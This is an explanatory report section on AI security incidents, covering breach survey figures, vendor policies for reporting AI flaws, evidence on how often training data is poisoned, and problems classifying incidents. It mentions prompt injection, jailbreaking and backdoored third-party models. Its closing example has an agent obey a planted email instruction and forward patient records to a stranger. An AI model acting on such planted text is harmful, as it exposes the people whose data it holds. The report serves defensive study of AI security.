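10 / 126 ≈ 8%  and  231 / 476 ≈ 49%

This large difference fits the idea that access controls prevent breaches. But a company that has just had an AI breach is also likely to conclude that its controls weren't "proper", even if it would have said they were before the breach.

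The rise from 13% to 21% is hard to interpret because another 8% of organisations in 2025 did not know whether anyone had compromised their AI in this way (IBM, 2025). If all of them had been victims, the 2025 figure would also have been 21%. Some of the increase could therefore come from companies getting better at recognising such incidents, and some from companies using more AI.

The 2025 report also breaks the incidents down by type, and organisations could choose more than one. Supply chain compromise, including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins, was the most common at 30%. It was followed by model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) at 24%, evasion (altering an input to fool a model) at 21%, prompt injection at 17% and poisoning at 15%. These figures cover only about 78 organisations, so the last two differ by roughly one company. The 24% for model inversion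 seems high for such a specialised attack, and some respondents may have used the term for any leak of data through a model.

In 2026, the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). IBM concludes that many AI breaches came from weaknesses around the model rather than in it. Companies don't seem to be tightening their oversight in response. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 68% had no governance for managing AI or detecting its unapproved use, up from 63%.

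### What vendors let outsiders report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the published policies of 264 AI vendors. The vendors came from nine product categories compiled by the market research company Gartner. They found that 96 of the vendors (36%) gave outsiders no way to report security flaws, not even an email address. Another 40% paid rewards for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave only a contact address.

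Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel, whereas 68% of vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms had none.

The researchers counted 140 places where a policy explicitly accepted or refused a type of AI fault. The table gives the main ones.

| Type of fault | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
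| Unauthorised access to data or functions | 17 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accepted 91% of the faults that their policies defined as a breach of a security goal, such as one customer reading another's data. They accepted faults in a model's output much less often. These rates are based on small numbers. For example, vendors accepted poisoning in six of seven mentions, but those mentions came from at most seven of the 264 vendors.

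Vendors that refused reports of a type of fault most often said that it had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) or was expected behaviour (seven). Others said that they couldn't reproduce such faults, that the risk was low, or that no patch was possible. OpenAI, for example, argued that model security issues are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly, although it offered another channel for reporting them.

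Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors explained how to report AI faults, though eight of them sent such reports to a separate channel that paid nothing. The 115 "silent" vendors had a reporting channel but no guidance on AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors included 96 with no channel and seven that refused AI reports outright. A silent vendor may still act on AI reports. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy doesn't mention them. But researchers can't know in advance whether a silent vendor will act, and may not bother to report.

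Flaws are also difficult to trace in products built on another company's model. If a nurse discovers that one odd sentence sends any message to the top of the hospital's queue, the fault may lie in the hospital's software or in the downloaded model. The study recommends that application vendors either pass reports of such flaws on to the model's developer or say whose model they use.

### Policies, incidents and research

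The same study compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with 260 papers from four leading security conferences. The incidents ran to the end of 2024 and involved 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The papers, like the policies, concentrated on technical attacks. More than 64% of the papers dealt with adversarial attacks and instruction tuning, and about a quarter dealt with extracting models or their training data.

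Vendors were also slow to change their policies. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

Part of the mismatch comes from how people collected the incidents and papers. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are far more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than a stolen model. Security conferences select papers on technical attacks. The comparison shows that vendors and security researchers pay little attention to the failures that reach the news, but it does not show that those failures are the most common or most harmful.

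Practitioners' fears don't closely match the research or their own experience. In the Microsoft interviews, poisoning got 10 votes and adversarial examples got two, although conference papers focus mainly on adversarial examples. None of the 28 organisations picked supply-chain attacks in 2020, but these were the most common type of AI incident in IBM's 2025 report. The two surveys covered different organisations and used different wording, and IBM's category is broader because it includes any compromised plug-in. Even so, a company that planned its defences around the 2020 ranking would have overlooked the supply chain.

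### Is poisoning rare or unnoticed?

Poisoning was the most feared threat, but it was the least common of the five types of incident that IBM listed. About 12 of the 78 organisations (15%) reported it, or 2% of the 600 surveyed. In the 2022 practitioner survey, two of 139 people reported it. These low figures mean that either poisoning is rare or its victims seldom notice it.

The best evidence that data poisoning is rare comes from data on who can access training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners, mostly in Europe and North America. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and the data was public in only 6.6%. The team also looked at 16 earlier papers on poisoning. In 13, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three even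 more. Few practitioners took 10–30% of their data from public sources, so the team concluded that many papers had studied situations that are rare in practice.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Among the practitioners who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have tampered with it earlier. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor. Attacks in newer experiments also poison far less than 10% of the data; Souly and colleagues used 250 documents. Keeping outsiders away doesn't stop insiders, such as the labelling staff in the one detailed case of poisoning.

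Organisations would probably also miss an attack. Most of the security engineers in the Microsoft interviews had no means of detecting attacks on machine learning. In IBM's 2025 data, only 30% of the organisations with an AI breach had robust validation of their training data. Outsiders or the attackers themselves revealed half of all the breaches IBM studied, but an attacker who has poisoned a model has little reason to reveal it.

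Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, which is roughly what random numbers would produce. The team discarded the question, though the practitioners may simply not have known the answer.

The amount of poisoning that goes unreported depends on how often victims notice it. If 2% of organisations report it and victims notice nine attacks in ten, the true rate is about 2.2%. If they notice one in five, it is 10%. A better test would compare organisations that check their training data with similar ones that don't. If detection is the main problem, those that check should report more poisoning. IBM asked about both data checks and poisoning, but about 12 cases of poisoning are too few for a useful comparison. The surveys give some reason to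 think that outsiders rarely poison data that a company collects and labels itself. They provide very little evidence about companies that use public data or other people's models.

### Missing answers and different labels

People who decline to answer may differ from those who take part. Nine people looked at the 2022 questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had not encountered the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work, and another declined because of confidentiality. Without the first nine, the survey probably makes the profession look better informed than it is. If people with something to hide declined, attacks would look rarer than they are. In the 2023 survey, a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the four questions about who could access their data and models. IBM's method excludes organisations that had no breach or never discovered one.

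Organisations also classify the same event differently. If a stranger copies the hospital's messages from its open storage folder, one manager might report an AI incident because the messages were training data, while another might report a cloud breach. A survey that offers only one of these descriptions will miss some cases.

Public registers of incidents can't easily correct such errors. In the 2025 version of *Mind the Gap*, a position paper on disclosing AI vulnerabilities, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents. Five relied on public sources such as news reports and research papers. Only one used anonymous reports, and it had 32 entries. The researchers also point out that the OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents has 29 fields but none for the attacker. An organisation could complete the form without recording that someone caused the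 harm deliberately.

AI agents will probably make security incidents harder to classify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that there is still no standard for reporting incidents involving agents. If an agent reads a planted instruction in an email and forwards patients' records to a stranger, one hospital might call it prompt injection, another a data breach, and a third a mistake by the employee who gave the agent access to the records.
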